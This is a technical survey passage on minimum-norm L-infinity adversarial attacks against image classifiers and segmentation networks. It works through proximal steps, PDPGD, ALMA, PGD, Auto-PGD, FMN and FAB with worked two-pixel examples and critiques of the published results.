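Each iteration of a proximal attack has two parts. A gradient step on the attack loss moves the perturbation to a new vector v, ignoring the norm. The proximal operator then replaces v with the vector u that minimises

β‖u‖∞ + ½‖u − v‖₂².

A larger β > 0 favours a small norm over staying close to v.

Write h for the norm of u. For a fixed h, the closest allowed vector to v is v itself with every coordinate clipped to the range from −h to h. Clipping moves coordinate i by (|v_i| − h)⁺, so the quantity to minimise depends only on h:

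βh + ½ Σ_i ((|v_i| − h)⁺)².

Its derivative with respect to h is β − Σ_i (|v_i| − h)⁺, which is zero when

Σ_i (|v_i| − h)⁺ = β.

The left side decreases as h increases, so only one h satisfies the equation. If β is at least ‖v‖₁, no positive h satisfies it, and the result is the zero vector.

For v = (0.5, 0.45, 0.1) and β = 0.15, the proximal step caps the coordinates at h = 0.4, because the amounts above that level (0.1, 0.05 and 0) add up to β. The result is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1), whose norm is 0.4. A subgradient step of size 0.15 on the norm would take the whole 0.15 from the first coordinate and give (0.35, 0.45, 0.1), whose norm is 0.45. The proximal step reaches a lower norm with the same total reduction because it lowers all the large coordinates together.

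The constant β is therefore the total slack above h. The proximal operator fixes this total and finds the threshold h, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack fixes its threshold and lets the total vary.

We can find h by sorting the magnitudes. If only the k largest need clipping, h is their sum minus β, divided by k. In the example, k = 1 gives 0.35, which is below the second coordinate, so that coordinate needs clipping too. With k = 2, h is (0.95 − 0.15)/2 = 0.4, which is above the third coordinate, so no others need clipping.

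The proximal step also finds the weights for tied coordinates, which automatic differentiation does not. It removes (0.1, 0.05, 0), which is β times (0.667, 0.333, 0), a subgradient of the norm at the result, (0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The proximal step therefore uses a subgradient at its end point, where the clipped coordinates are equal, whereas an ordinary subgradient step uses one at its starting point, where a single coordinate is usually the largest.

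The removed part is also the projection of v onto the L1 ball of radius β, meaning the closest vector to v whose absolute values sum to at most β. Many papers write the operator as v minus this projection because fast code for computing the projection already exists.

### A proximal attack on two pixels

The two-pixel example shows the effect on a whole attack. As before, the attack starts at (0.5, 0.45) with the hinge loss, c = 0.6 and a step size of 0.1, which makes β = 0.1.

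| Step | After the gradient step | After clipping | w·δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.560, 0.504) | (0.482, 0.482) | 0.916 |
| 2 | (0.542, 0.536) | (0.489, 0.489) | 0.929 |
| 3 | (0.549, 0.543) | (0.496, 0.496) | 0.942 |
| 4 | (0.556, 0.550) | (0.503, 0.503) | 0.956 |

The coordinates become equal after one step and then increase together. The attack succeeds at step 4 with a norm of 0.503, less than 1% above the optimum. Direct descent on the norm also succeeds at step 4, but with a norm of 0.54.

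At step 5 the perturbation falls back to (0.453, 0.453), and the attack doesn't succeed again until step 12. The proximal operator handles the kink in the norm, but the attack loss still has a kink at the boundary. Proximal attacks therefore need a smoother loss, shorter steps near the end, or at least a record of the best perturbation so far.

The proximal step's advantage grows with the number of coordinates. If 3,072 coordinates have equal magnitude, one proximal step lowers each by β/3,072, whereas subgradient descent needs 3,072 steps to lower them all.

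### An earlier splitting method

The ADMM attack framework of 2018, which ran Adam on the norm in isolation, was already solving this proximal problem. ADMM stands for the alternating direction method of multipliers. It gives the norm and the attack loss separate copies of the perturbation, z and δ, and uses a vector of multipliers, y, to make the copies agree. In its standard form it repeats three updates:

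1. Choose z to minimise ‖z‖∞ + (ρ/2)‖z − δ − y‖₂².
2. Choose δ to minimise c·f(x + δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − z + y‖₂².
3. Add δ − z to y.

The z update applies the proximal operator to δ + y, with β = 1/ρ. Sorting and clipping would compute this update exactly, so the inner run of Adam was unnecessary for this norm.

ADMM's multipliers do not replace the penalty weight c. Rony and colleagues point out that in two closely related ADMM attacks, the multipliers enforce only the agreement between the copies. The requirement to fool the classifier stays in an ordinary Carlini–Wagner penalty, so the attacker still has to choose c.

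### PDPGD as a two-player game

*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021), short for primal-dual proximal gradient descent, combines the proximal step with a penalty weight that changes during the attack. The perturbation is the primal variable, and this weight on the constraint is the dual variable.

They start from the Lagrangian

‖δ‖ + λ·[the attack fails],

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier still gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. (Their printed formula has the opposite condition, but their description makes the intended meaning clear.) They interpret the optimisation as a game. One player chooses δ to make the Lagrangian small, and the other chooses λ to make it large. While the attack fails, the λ-player benefits from raising λ, which makes failure more expensive for the δ-player.

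The bracket has no useful gradient, so the δ-player uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^m) as a smooth substitute, where m is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The λ-player still uses the actual outcome, success or failure. One iteration of the attack works as follows, with η as the step size.

1. Take a gradient step on the logistic loss alone.
2. Apply the proximal operator of the norm with β = η/c.
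3. Clip the image to valid pixel values.
4. Raise c if the attack fails, and lower it if the attack succeeds.
5. Record the perturbation if it succeeds and is no larger than the best one so far.

The attack stores c as a ratio of two positive weights that add up to 1, one on the loss and one on the norm. It updates them by multiplication, so neither can become negative. A larger c reduces β, so the attack clips less and can change the image more.

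The published formula can raise the weight c but not lower it, because its gradient with respect to c is 1 when the attack fails and 0 when it succeeds. Matyasko and Chau write that c can fall after a success, so anyone reimplementing the attack from the formula would need to add a term that lowers it, such as −1 when the attack succeeds.

Adjusting c is essential with this loss. The hinge loss put the minimum of the two-pixel problem at exactly 0.5 for every c above 0.526. The logistic loss has no kink, so its minimum moves continuously with c:

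| Fixed penalty weight c | Norm of the minimiser |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.445 (fails) |
| 1.053 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 1.042 |

Only c = 1.053 gives the right answer. This is twice the Lagrange multiplier because the logistic loss has slope ½ at the boundary. A fixed weight of 2 would more than double the norm. PDPGD's update pushes c towards 1.053 from both sides, since the attack fails at smaller values and succeeds at larger ones. On networks with larger logits, the logistic loss is closer to a hinge, so errors in c matter less.

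In theory, proximal steps converge faster than subgradient descent. For convex problems, Matyasko and Chau give an error proportional to 1/T after T proximal steps, compared with 1/√T for subgradient descent. Neither rate applies directly to the attack, because the neural network makes the loss non-convex.

Another complication is that the players in the game optimise different functions, and one player's gain is not an equal loss for the other. Matyasko and Chau cite a result about correlated equilibrium, a weaker form of equilibrium that concerns the players' choices over the whole run. This result doesn't show that any particular perturbation is the smallest.

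One run of PDPGD takes 500 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner used up to 200,000 steps per image to search for c. For the reported results, Matyasko and Chau ran the attack from 10 or 100 random perturbations, or fewer on large images, and then refined the best result for another 500 iterations. This takes 5,500 iterations with 10 starts and 50,500 with 100. They also chose the step size for each model and dataset from three values. With these settings, PDPGD found slightly smaller L-infinity perturbations on average than the other minimum-norm attacks they tested.

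Their timings suggest that the proximal operator adds noticeable time on small networks, although they describe its extra work as negligible next to a pass through the network. With 100 restarts on MNIST, the L-infinity attack took 1,805 seconds for 1,000 images and the L2 attack took 965. Both need one forward and one backward pass per iteration, so the sorting probably accounts for much of the difference. On CIFAR-10 the L-infinity attack took only 20% longer.

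### Updating the weight with an augmented Lagrangian

PDPGD's weight responds only to success or failure. An augmented Lagrangian method also uses the size of the violation. Write g for the attack loss without its cut-off at zero, so that g is positive while the attack fails. The classical version minimises

‖δ‖ + ( max(0, μ + ρg)² − μ² ) / (2ρ),

where μ is an estimate of the multiplier and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. After each minimisation, μ takes the value max(0, μ + ρg), which is the slope of the penalty at the point just found.

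In the two-pixel example with μ = 0 and ρ = 20, the penalty is the squared penalty with c = 10, whose minimiser had a norm of 0.486 and narrowly failed. At that point g is 0.0263, so the new μ is 20 × 0.0263 = 0.526, which is exactly the Lagrange multiplier. The next minimisation gives a norm of 0.5, which the squared penalty alone would need an infinite weight to reach. One update is enough in the linear case, but a network needs many because its gradient changes with the image.

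Rony and colleagues built their attack, ALMA, on this principle. They found the textbook method too slow for attacks because it nearly completes each minimisation before changing μ, so ALMA changes μ after every gradient step.

It also uses a penalty function with a steeper slope, which makes μ rise faster while the attack fails:

P(g) = μg + μρg² + ρ²g³/6 for g ≥ 0,  and  P(g) = μg/(1 − ρg) for g < 0.

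The quantity g is the correct logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The division makes g independent of the overall scale of the logits, and g is at most 1. Both μ and ρ start at 1. With these values, if g is 1, the slope is 3.5, so the proposed new μ is 3.5 times the old one. If g is −1, the slope is 0.25.

Such large changes make μ unstable, so ALMA averages each new value with earlier ones. On one MNIST image, the final L2 norm was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. Every ten steps, ALMA also multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and g has not fallen by at least 5%. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds and then shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value by the end of the run.

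ALMA covers the L1 and L2 norms and three measures of visual difference. CIEDE2000 compares colours in a way designed to match human vision, LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes from two images, and SSIM compares local image structure. ALMA does not cover the L-infinity norm. It differentiates the distance at every step, so that norm would bring back the sparse subgradients.

The L2 results nevertheless show how many iterations the multiplier update can save. Averaged over three CIFAR-10 networks, ALMA reached a median norm of 0.40 in 100 iterations. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which searches over c, took about 8,000 to reach the same median. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA succeeded on all images in 1,000 iterations, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on less than 3% of them in 90,000.

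The search over c did better in some cases. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini–Wagner attack reached a median LPIPS distance of 0.0047, compared with 0.0060 for ALMA, though ALMA used less than a sixth as many iterations.

### Two million constraints in one attack

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. An attack that fools it at every pixel must satisfy one constraint per pixel. Images in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so attacking one involves more than two million constraints. A binary search over a single penalty weight cannot set a separate weight for each constraint.

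Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, a paper from the CVPR conference in 2023, extend ALMA to this problem and to the L-infinity norm. Their attack, ALMA prox, gives every pixel j its own multiplier μ_j and penalty strength ρ_j:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + Σ_j P(g_j, ρ_j, μ_j)  subject to  x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The penalties are smooth enough for gradient steps, and a proximal step handles the norm and the pixel limits. The attack counts as successful once 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified.

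A few pixels may be almost impossible to misclassify, and their multipliers would keep rising and enlarge the whole perturbation. ALMA prox therefore drops the constraints furthest from being satisfied, gradually reducing the share it keeps from 100% to 99% by the last iteration. It also multiplies every g_j by a common factor between 0.1 and 1, which rises by about 2% whenever too few pixels are misclassified and falls by about 2% otherwise.

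#### Pixel limits inside the proximal step

PDPGD applies the proximal operator first and then clips to the pixel limits, which doesn't generally give the best compromise between the two. For example, if v = (0.5, 0.45) and β = 0.1, but the first pixel can rise by only 0.3, the proximal operator gives (0.425, 0.425) and clipping reduces this to (0.3, 0.425). Three quarters of β went towards lowering the first pixel, which clipping would have lowered anyway. Solving for both conditions together gives (0.3, 0.35), which has a smaller norm.

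Rony and colleagues find the joint solution by searching over h. For each h, the best vector is v clipped to the pixel limits and to the range from −h to h. The objective then depends only on h and is convex, so they minimise it with a ternary search, which compares the objective at two points inside the current interval and discards the third of the interval that cannot contain the minimum. Finding h to within 0.00001 takes at most 29 rounds, none of which uses the network.

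On random vectors of 262,144 coordinates, the ternary search was generally faster and more accurate than three general iterative methods. One of those methods sometimes finished sooner, but its solutions were worse on average.

#### Matching the step sizes

Both PDPGD and ALMA prox scale their gradient steps separately for each coordinate, as Adam does. PDPGD's proximal step doesn't use the same scaling. Rony and colleagues object that this mismatch makes convergence hard to analyse, and that even on a convex problem such a method can settle at the wrong point. ALMA prox uses the same scaling in both steps. If s_i is the weight on coordinate i in the squared distance, the clipping level without pixel limits satisfies

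Σ_i s_i(|v_i| − h)⁺ = β.

For the L-infinity norm, the mismatch matters less than this objection suggests. At a point where PDPGD stops moving, the scaled gradient of the loss must balance a subgradient of the norm. Scaling each coordinate by a positive number doesn't change the signs of the gradient's entries or which ones are zero, so the original gradient also balances a subgradient, but at a different value of c. PDPGD's dual update already adjusts c, so it can compensate. This argument ignores the pixel limits and doesn't show that the attack converges. It also doesn't apply to the L2 norm, where the sizes of the gradient's entries determine the direction of the solution.

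Proximal gradient methods are guaranteed to converge globally for convex problems and locally for some non-convex ones. These guarantees assume a fixed objective, but ALMA prox changes its multipliers, constraint set and scaling as it runs. The guarantees therefore support its design but don't prove that it converges.

#### What the segmentation attack achieved

Rony and colleagues tested the attack on Cityscapes and on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Their main baseline was DAG (dense adversary generation), which keeps adding gradients until enough pixels are misclassified, without minimising the norm. They also adapted classification attacks, including PGD with a 13-step binary search over its budget, PDPGD, and FMN, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its budget as it runs. The minimum-norm attacks had 500 iterations.

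The table gives median L-infinity norms on Cityscapes in units of 1/255, one brightness level of an 8-bit image. The regular network is DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the robust one is a DeepLabV3 network trained to resist attacks. A targeted attack must produce a specified, plausible street layout. Failed attacks count as 255.

| Attack | Regular, untargeted | Regular, targeted | Robust, untargeted | Robust, targeted |
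|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, larger step | 6.30 | 11.34 | 16.99 | 31.60 |
| PGD, best version | 17.75 | 3.49 | – | – |
| FMN | 1.97 | 255 | 37.54 | 255 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 14.51 | 43.61 | 255 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 3.64 |

ALMA prox found the smallest perturbations in every column and was also more consistent. In the untargeted attack on the regular network, its average norm was 0.26, close to its median. FMN's average was 96.57 because it failed on about 35% of the images.

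The differences were smaller on Pascal VOC when the target was to label everything as background. For the same type of regular network, the medians were 0.25 for ALMA prox, 0.28 for PDPGD and 0.37 for the best version of PGD. Background is already the most common class there, so many pixels need no change.

ALMA prox and PDPGD both use the proximal operator, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The separate multipliers are a likely cause, since PDPGD was designed for a single constraint. The attacks also differ in their losses, scaling and handling of pixel limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

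The results show that segmentation networks are less robust than an earlier study suggested. That study reported an overlap score of around 50% under changes of one brightness level, but ALMA prox reduced the regular network's score to 2.1% with changes of at most 0.55 of a level.

Perturbations this small would be lost when the image is saved in an ordinary 8-bit format. If the original image has 8-bit values and no coordinate changes by half a level or more, rounding restores the original exactly. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces valid 8-bit images. A norm of 0.24 levels therefore measures how close the decision boundary is, but an attacker who has to save the image in 8 bits would need a larger change.

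### An L-infinity penalty inside a fixed budget

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, use a primal-dual method for a different purpose. They study transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against others whose parameters are unknown. These attacks normally have a fixed budget ε. The strongest ones push many coordinates to the limit, which leaves visible speckle. Their method, ST, adds the norm to the objective while keeping the budget:

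maximise J(x + δ) − κ‖δ‖∞  subject to  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  and  x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

J is the classification loss, which the attack tries to raise, and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

To avoid differentiating the norm, Dai and colleagues rewrite it as a maximisation over a dual vector z:

κ‖δ‖∞ = max z·δ  over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ κ.

The best z is κ times a subgradient of the norm, so at (0.5, 0.45) with κ = 1 it is (1, 0). ST updates δ and z in turn:

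δ_new = Proj( δ + η(a − z) )  and  z_new = Proj₁( z + σ(2δ_new − δ) ).

Here, a is the direction that the original transfer attack would take, and η and σ are step sizes. Proj clips the perturbation to the budget and the pixel limits, while Proj₁ projects z onto the vectors with ‖z‖₁ ≤ κ. The dual vector z builds up on coordinates where δ stays large, and the next step on δ pushes those coordinates back. Since z changes gradually, it can spread its weight over many coordinates instead of jumping from one to another.

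This arrangement also avoids a proximal step that combines the norm with the budget and the pixel limits. Dai and colleagues say they chose this design partly because that step has no closed form. The step is still easy to compute numerically, as ALMA prox does with a ternary search, so avoiding it is a convenience.

#### Gains in visual quality

Dai and colleagues added ST to seven transfer attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with ε = 16/255. On average, LPIPS fell by 17% and NIQE, which measures how unnatural an image looks, fell by 14%. Success rates rose slightly for six attacks and fell from 96.1% to 95.7% for the strongest.

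They also replaced the L-infinity penalty with L2 and L1 penalties in one of the attacks, MI-FGSM (a sign-based method with momentum). Lower LPIPS and NIQE are better.

| Penalty added to MI-FGSM | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 |
| L-infinity | 44.2% | 0.198 | 10.36 |
| L2 | 44.6% | 0.258 | 9.52 |
| L1 | 42.4% | 0.241 | 7.68 |

The L-infinity penalty scored best on LPIPS and most other quality measures. Dai and colleagues write that it also gave the highest success rate, but their figures show a slightly higher rate for the L2 penalty.

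ST usually does not reduce the L-infinity norm. In most experiments, the largest change equals ε both with and without the penalty. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces the number of coordinates at the limit, which would improve the image without reducing the largest change. They don't report how many coordinates are at the limit.

With ST, an attack can sometimes achieve the same success rate on a smaller budget. To fool about half of the networks and images, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 without ST and 20/255 with it. A stronger attack needed 6/255 with or without ST.

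The reported improvements may be somewhat optimistic, because Dai and colleagues chose κ separately for each attack using the same 1,000 images on which they measured the results. The gains were also smaller when they computed the perturbations on a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-50. With the transformer, LPIPS fell by an average of 7% over three attacks.

#### Where the guarantee stops

Dai and colleagues prove that the updates converge to an optimal solution under three conditions. The negative of the classification loss must be convex and smooth, a must be its exact ascent direction, and the step sizes must satisfy

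1/η − σ > L/2,

where L limits how fast the gradient can change. A neural network violates the convexity condition. Most of the transfer attacks also replace the exact gradient with momentum or an average over altered images, and they run for only ten iterations, while the theorem describes the limit of an endless run.

The default step sizes also fall outside the theorem, which requires ησ to be less than 1. With η = 1.6/255 and σ = 160, the product is about 1.004. Dai and colleagues justify these values with a simplified model that leaves out the classification loss and both projections, and whose updates remain stable until ησ reaches 4/3. The evidence for the full attack is experimental. Results with MI-FGSM stayed usable for σ from 60 to 260, most of which is too large for the theorem or for the simplified model's stability limit.

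## How do projected gradient methods avoid the norm?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the norm as a constraint rather than putting it in the objective. The attacker fixes a budget ε, and PGD lowers the attack loss while keeping every coordinate of the perturbation between −ε and ε. PGD never differentiates the norm, so it avoids the sparse subgradients that slow direct descent.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use PGD both to attack networks and to train more robust ones. One iteration for the L-infinity norm is

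δ_new = Proj( δ − η·sign(∇f(x + δ)) ).

Here η is the step size, sign replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0, and Proj moves the result to the nearest allowed perturbation.

### The sign step and clipping

The sign step is the steepest descent step under the L-infinity norm. Let g be the gradient of the attack loss, and suppose a step v can change each coordinate by at most η. The step changes the loss by about g·v, which is at least −η‖g‖₁ by Hölder's inequality. The step v = −η·sign(g) attains this bound.

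An ordinary gradient step moves the less sensitive coordinates by less than the norm allows. In the two-pixel example, a sign step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.19, while a gradient step whose largest coordinate is 0.1 lowers it by 0.181. The gap can be much larger on an image. If one of 3,072 coordinates has ten times the partial derivative of the others, the gradient step achieves about a tenth of the sign step's reduction.

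Mądry and colleagues give the more practical reason that the sign makes the step size easier to choose. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η, however large or small the network's gradients are.

Projection is just as simple. Each pixel must lie between x_i − ε and x_i + ε, and also between 0 and 1. Clipping to these two ranges, in either order, gives the nearest allowed value. Clipping also does not change the gradient, whereas the tanh variant with a fixed bound shrinks it near the limit.

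In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5, one sign step of 0.5 from the original image reaches the optimal perturbation, (0.5, 0.5). One step is also enough with pixel limits. If the pixels start at 0.7 and 0.2 and ε is 0.722, a step of 0.722 followed by clipping gives (0.3, 0.722), the smallest successful perturbation.

The attack finds the smallest perturbation here only because ε was set to the right value. With ε = 0.6, a single step of 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.6), which is 20% larger than necessary. A successful PGD run normally uses the whole budget ε.

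### Why deep networks need many steps

A single step relies on the gradient at the original image. That gradient is correct everywhere for a linear classifier, but in a network it changes as hidden units switch on and off, so a pixel that should rise at first may need to fall later. PGD therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

Mądry and colleagues note that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step works nearly as well as many. When ε is larger, more steps help. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty.

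Depending on where it starts, PGD can miss a successful perturbation within ε no matter how many steps it takes. The earlier network with two hidden units has its smallest successful perturbation at (−0.4, −0.4), but its gradient at the original image points towards (0.5, 0.5). With ε = 0.4375, PGD from the original image therefore ends at (0.4375, 0.4375) and fails.

Random starts can fix this. The second unit is on at about 39% of the starting points in that square, and small sign steps from any of these points lead to a successful perturbation. Ten random starts would all fail less than 1% of the time.

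Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations with very similar losses. They therefore conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find perturbations with significantly higher loss.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same fault can affect every run. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes a CIFAR-10 network that kept 90.2% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 under PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the network's logits by a million doesn't change its predictions, but it cut the measured robust accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size cut it further, to 2.5%.

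The original logits were so large that the softmax saturated, as in defensive distillation. The sign step ignores the gradient's size, but it can't recover a gradient that has rounded to zero, because the sign of zero is zero.

### From a budget to a minimum

Bisection turns any fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack. The attacker starts with an interval that should contain the smallest successful norm and runs the attack with the budget ε set to the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the interval's new upper end if the attack succeeds and its new lower end if it fails. After k runs, an interval of initial width U has width U/2^k. If the interval starts as [0, 1], eight runs narrow it to a width of 1/256, about one brightness level of an 8-bit image.

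*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) ran this search with Auto-PGD, an improved version of PGD, on 128 CIFAR-10 images. The search started with the interval from 0 to 32/255 and took five steps, which narrowed the interval to a width of 1/255. The median norm after each step was 0.062, 0.062, 0.062, 0.054 and 0.054. The paper's printed formula uses half the interval's width instead of its midpoint, but its description makes clear that the midpoint was intended.

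Those medians are what we would expect from an image on which the attack succeeds at 16/255 and 14/255 but fails at 8/255, 12/255 and 13/255. For such an image, the search only narrows the smallest norm to between 0.051 and 0.055. Mura and colleagues compare the final median of 0.054 with 0.053 for their own minimum-norm attack, but five halvings can't resolve a difference that small.

The upper end of the interval is also more trustworthy than the lower end, because it comes with a perturbation that fools the network, which anyone can check. At the lower end, the attack only failed to find such a perturbation. Mura and colleagues compare this with searching for bugs in software, where finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

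Bisection cannot recover from a false failure, because it never again tests a budget smaller than the one that failed. On the network with two hidden units, bisection with PGD from the original image succeeds at 0.5, then fails at 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and every later midpoint. It converges on 0.5, although the true minimum is 0.4. More halvings would narrow the search interval without correcting this error.

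To plot robust accuracy at a few chosen budgets, the attacker can run PGD once per budget instead of bisecting. Starting with the smallest budget lets the attacker skip images for which it has already found an adversarial perturbation, since a perturbation that fits one budget also fits any larger one.

### Auto-PGD

Even when the norm is removed from the objective, sign steps of a fixed length can jump back and forth across the best value for a pixel, just as fixed-step gradient descent on |z| does across zero.

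Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that a fixed step doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems. They add that the loss usually stops improving after a few iterations, so a longer run of ordinary PGD isn't necessarily a stronger attack. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress stalls:

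1. Set the step size η to 2ε.
2. Take a sign step from δ and project it. Call the result z.
3. Move to Proj( δ + 0.75(z − δ) + 0.25(δ − δ_prev) ), where δ_prev is the previous perturbation.
4. Record the perturbation with the best loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left η unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
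6. After halving η, return to the best perturbation found so far.

The first step size, 2ε, is large enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. The last term in step 3 is momentum, which repeats part of the previous move. This term uses the positions after clipping, so clipping doesn't interfere with it.

The checkpoints come closer together as the run proceeds. With 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size can drop no lower than ε/128. A run with a larger iteration limit explores for longer, so its loss improves more slowly at first but ends at a better value.

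Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. Average robust accuracy was 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points lower under Auto-PGD than under the best fixed-step version, depending on the loss. Changing the loss had a bigger effect. With the best fixed-step version, replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. They also proposed a loss that scales this difference as ALMA does.

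Auto-PGD still needs an iteration limit. Liang and colleagues ran it for 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images and for 1,000 on 85 ImageNet-100 images, and recorded when each run found its best result. They conclude that the default limit mostly stops the attack too early. But part of the delay comes from the step-size schedule. Auto-PGD keeps its steps large for longer when the limit is 500 iterations, so it would find its best result later than with a limit of 100, even if the two results were equally good.

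### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Bisection completes a whole attack before it changes ε. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which changes ε after every gradient step. The paper starts from the problem of minimising ε subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and misclassification, which is the shared-bound problem with t renamed ε. FMN adjusts the bound with a simple rule, so it does not require a constrained solver.

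Let L be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, so that L is negative once the attack succeeds. The attack starts with δ = 0 and repeats this loop:

1. Compute L and its gradient g at the current perturbation.
2. If the attack has never succeeded, set ε to ‖δ‖∞ + L/‖g‖₁.
3. If the current perturbation fails but an earlier one succeeded, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. If the current perturbation succeeds, record it if it is the smallest so far. Multiply ε by 1 − γ, or set ε to the smallest successful norm if that is lower.
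5. Move δ by a distance α in the direction that lowers L.
6. Clip δ to the range from −ε to ε, then clip the image to valid pixel values.

The formula in step 2 estimates the distance to the decision boundary as if the network were linear. It is the closed form m/‖w‖₁ again, with L as the remaining margin.

Both γ and α shrink during the run. With K iterations in total, the value of γ at iteration k is

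γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. Pintor and colleagues start γ at 0.05 or 0.3 and end at 0.0001. The bound therefore changes by 5% or 30% per step at first and by a hundredth of a percent at the end.

In the two-pixel example, the first estimate is 0.95/1.9 = 0.5, which is already the optimum. Suppose that γ is 0.05, that α is large enough to push both coordinates to the bound, and that a perturbation exactly on the boundary counts as a success. The attack then succeeds with a bound of 0.5, fails at 0.475 and 0.499, succeeds at 0.524, and fails at 0.498. It keeps crossing the boundary in smaller steps as γ decays, and returns (0.5, 0.5) as the best perturbation.

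PDPGD also responds to success and failure, but it adjusts the penalty weight c, whose best value can vary by orders of magnitude between images. FMN adjusts the perturbation size ε directly, so a factor of 1.05 changes the size by about 5% on every network. Unlike bisection, FMN can also recover from a false failure, because it can lower ε again after any later success.

The original FMN scales the gradient to an L2 length of 1 instead of using the sign step. When α is 1, this moves each of 3,072 equally sensitive coordinates by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues compensate by setting α between 10 and 1,000 for the L-infinity norm. They acknowledge that for this norm FMN performs only about as well as earlier attacks, especially on robust networks, whose gradients may be noisy or nearly flat around the original image.

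Mura and colleagues' version, HO-FMN, replaces this step with the sign step and lets the attacker choose the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule. For each of 12 combinations, it tries 32 settings on a sample of images, most of them chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings will give a small median perturbation.

Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, so trying all 12 would take nearly an hour, and the attacker has to repeat this for every new network. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN finds its minimum in about 5 seconds, compared with about 20 for bisection with Auto-PGD, but the 5 seconds exclude tuning. Tuning is worthwhile when the attacker runs the tuned attack on many images.

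### Following the decision boundary

The next two attacks do minimise the L-infinity norm, but only within a subproblem that approximates the network's decision boundary as a flat surface.

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also by Croce and Hein, builds on DeepFool. At each iteration, it replaces the boundary with a linear approximation and finds the nearest point on that approximation within the pixel limits. For the L-infinity norm, it can find this point just by sorting the coordinates by how far each can move before reaching a pixel limit.

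DeepFool ignores the pixel limits in this step and clips afterwards. When the two pixels start at 0.7 and 0.2, it computes changes of (0.5, 0.5), then clips them to (0.3, 0.5) so that the first pixel doesn't exceed 1. The clipped changes fall short of the boundary. FAB computes changes of (0.3, 0.722) directly.

FAB also does more than DeepFool to stay near the original image. It solves the small problem twice, once from the current point and once from the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two solutions. It steps slightly past the approximate boundary to make fooling the network more likely. Whenever the result fools the network, the attack moves it 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. At the end, a short search along the line between the best result and the original image finds a closer point that still fools the network.

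FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits does not affect it. It reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% on the network whose large logits made PGD fail. The standard version needs the gradient of every class's logit, which takes a lot of computation and memory with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A targeted version uses only one alternative class at a time.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, that starts from an image the network already puts in another class, often far from the original. The attack finds the boundary with up to ten bisection steps along the line between the two images, then follows it towards the original. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable at the boundary.

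Each step s solves

minimise ‖δ + s‖∞  subject to  b·s = c,  ‖s‖₂² ≤ r  and  x + δ + s ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

In this problem, b is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, and c is the value that puts the new point on the linearised boundary. The limit r keeps the step short enough for the linear approximation to hold, and it is the attack's only important setting. General solvers were too slow and numerically unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own iterative methods from the dual problem, whose variables are the constraints' multipliers.

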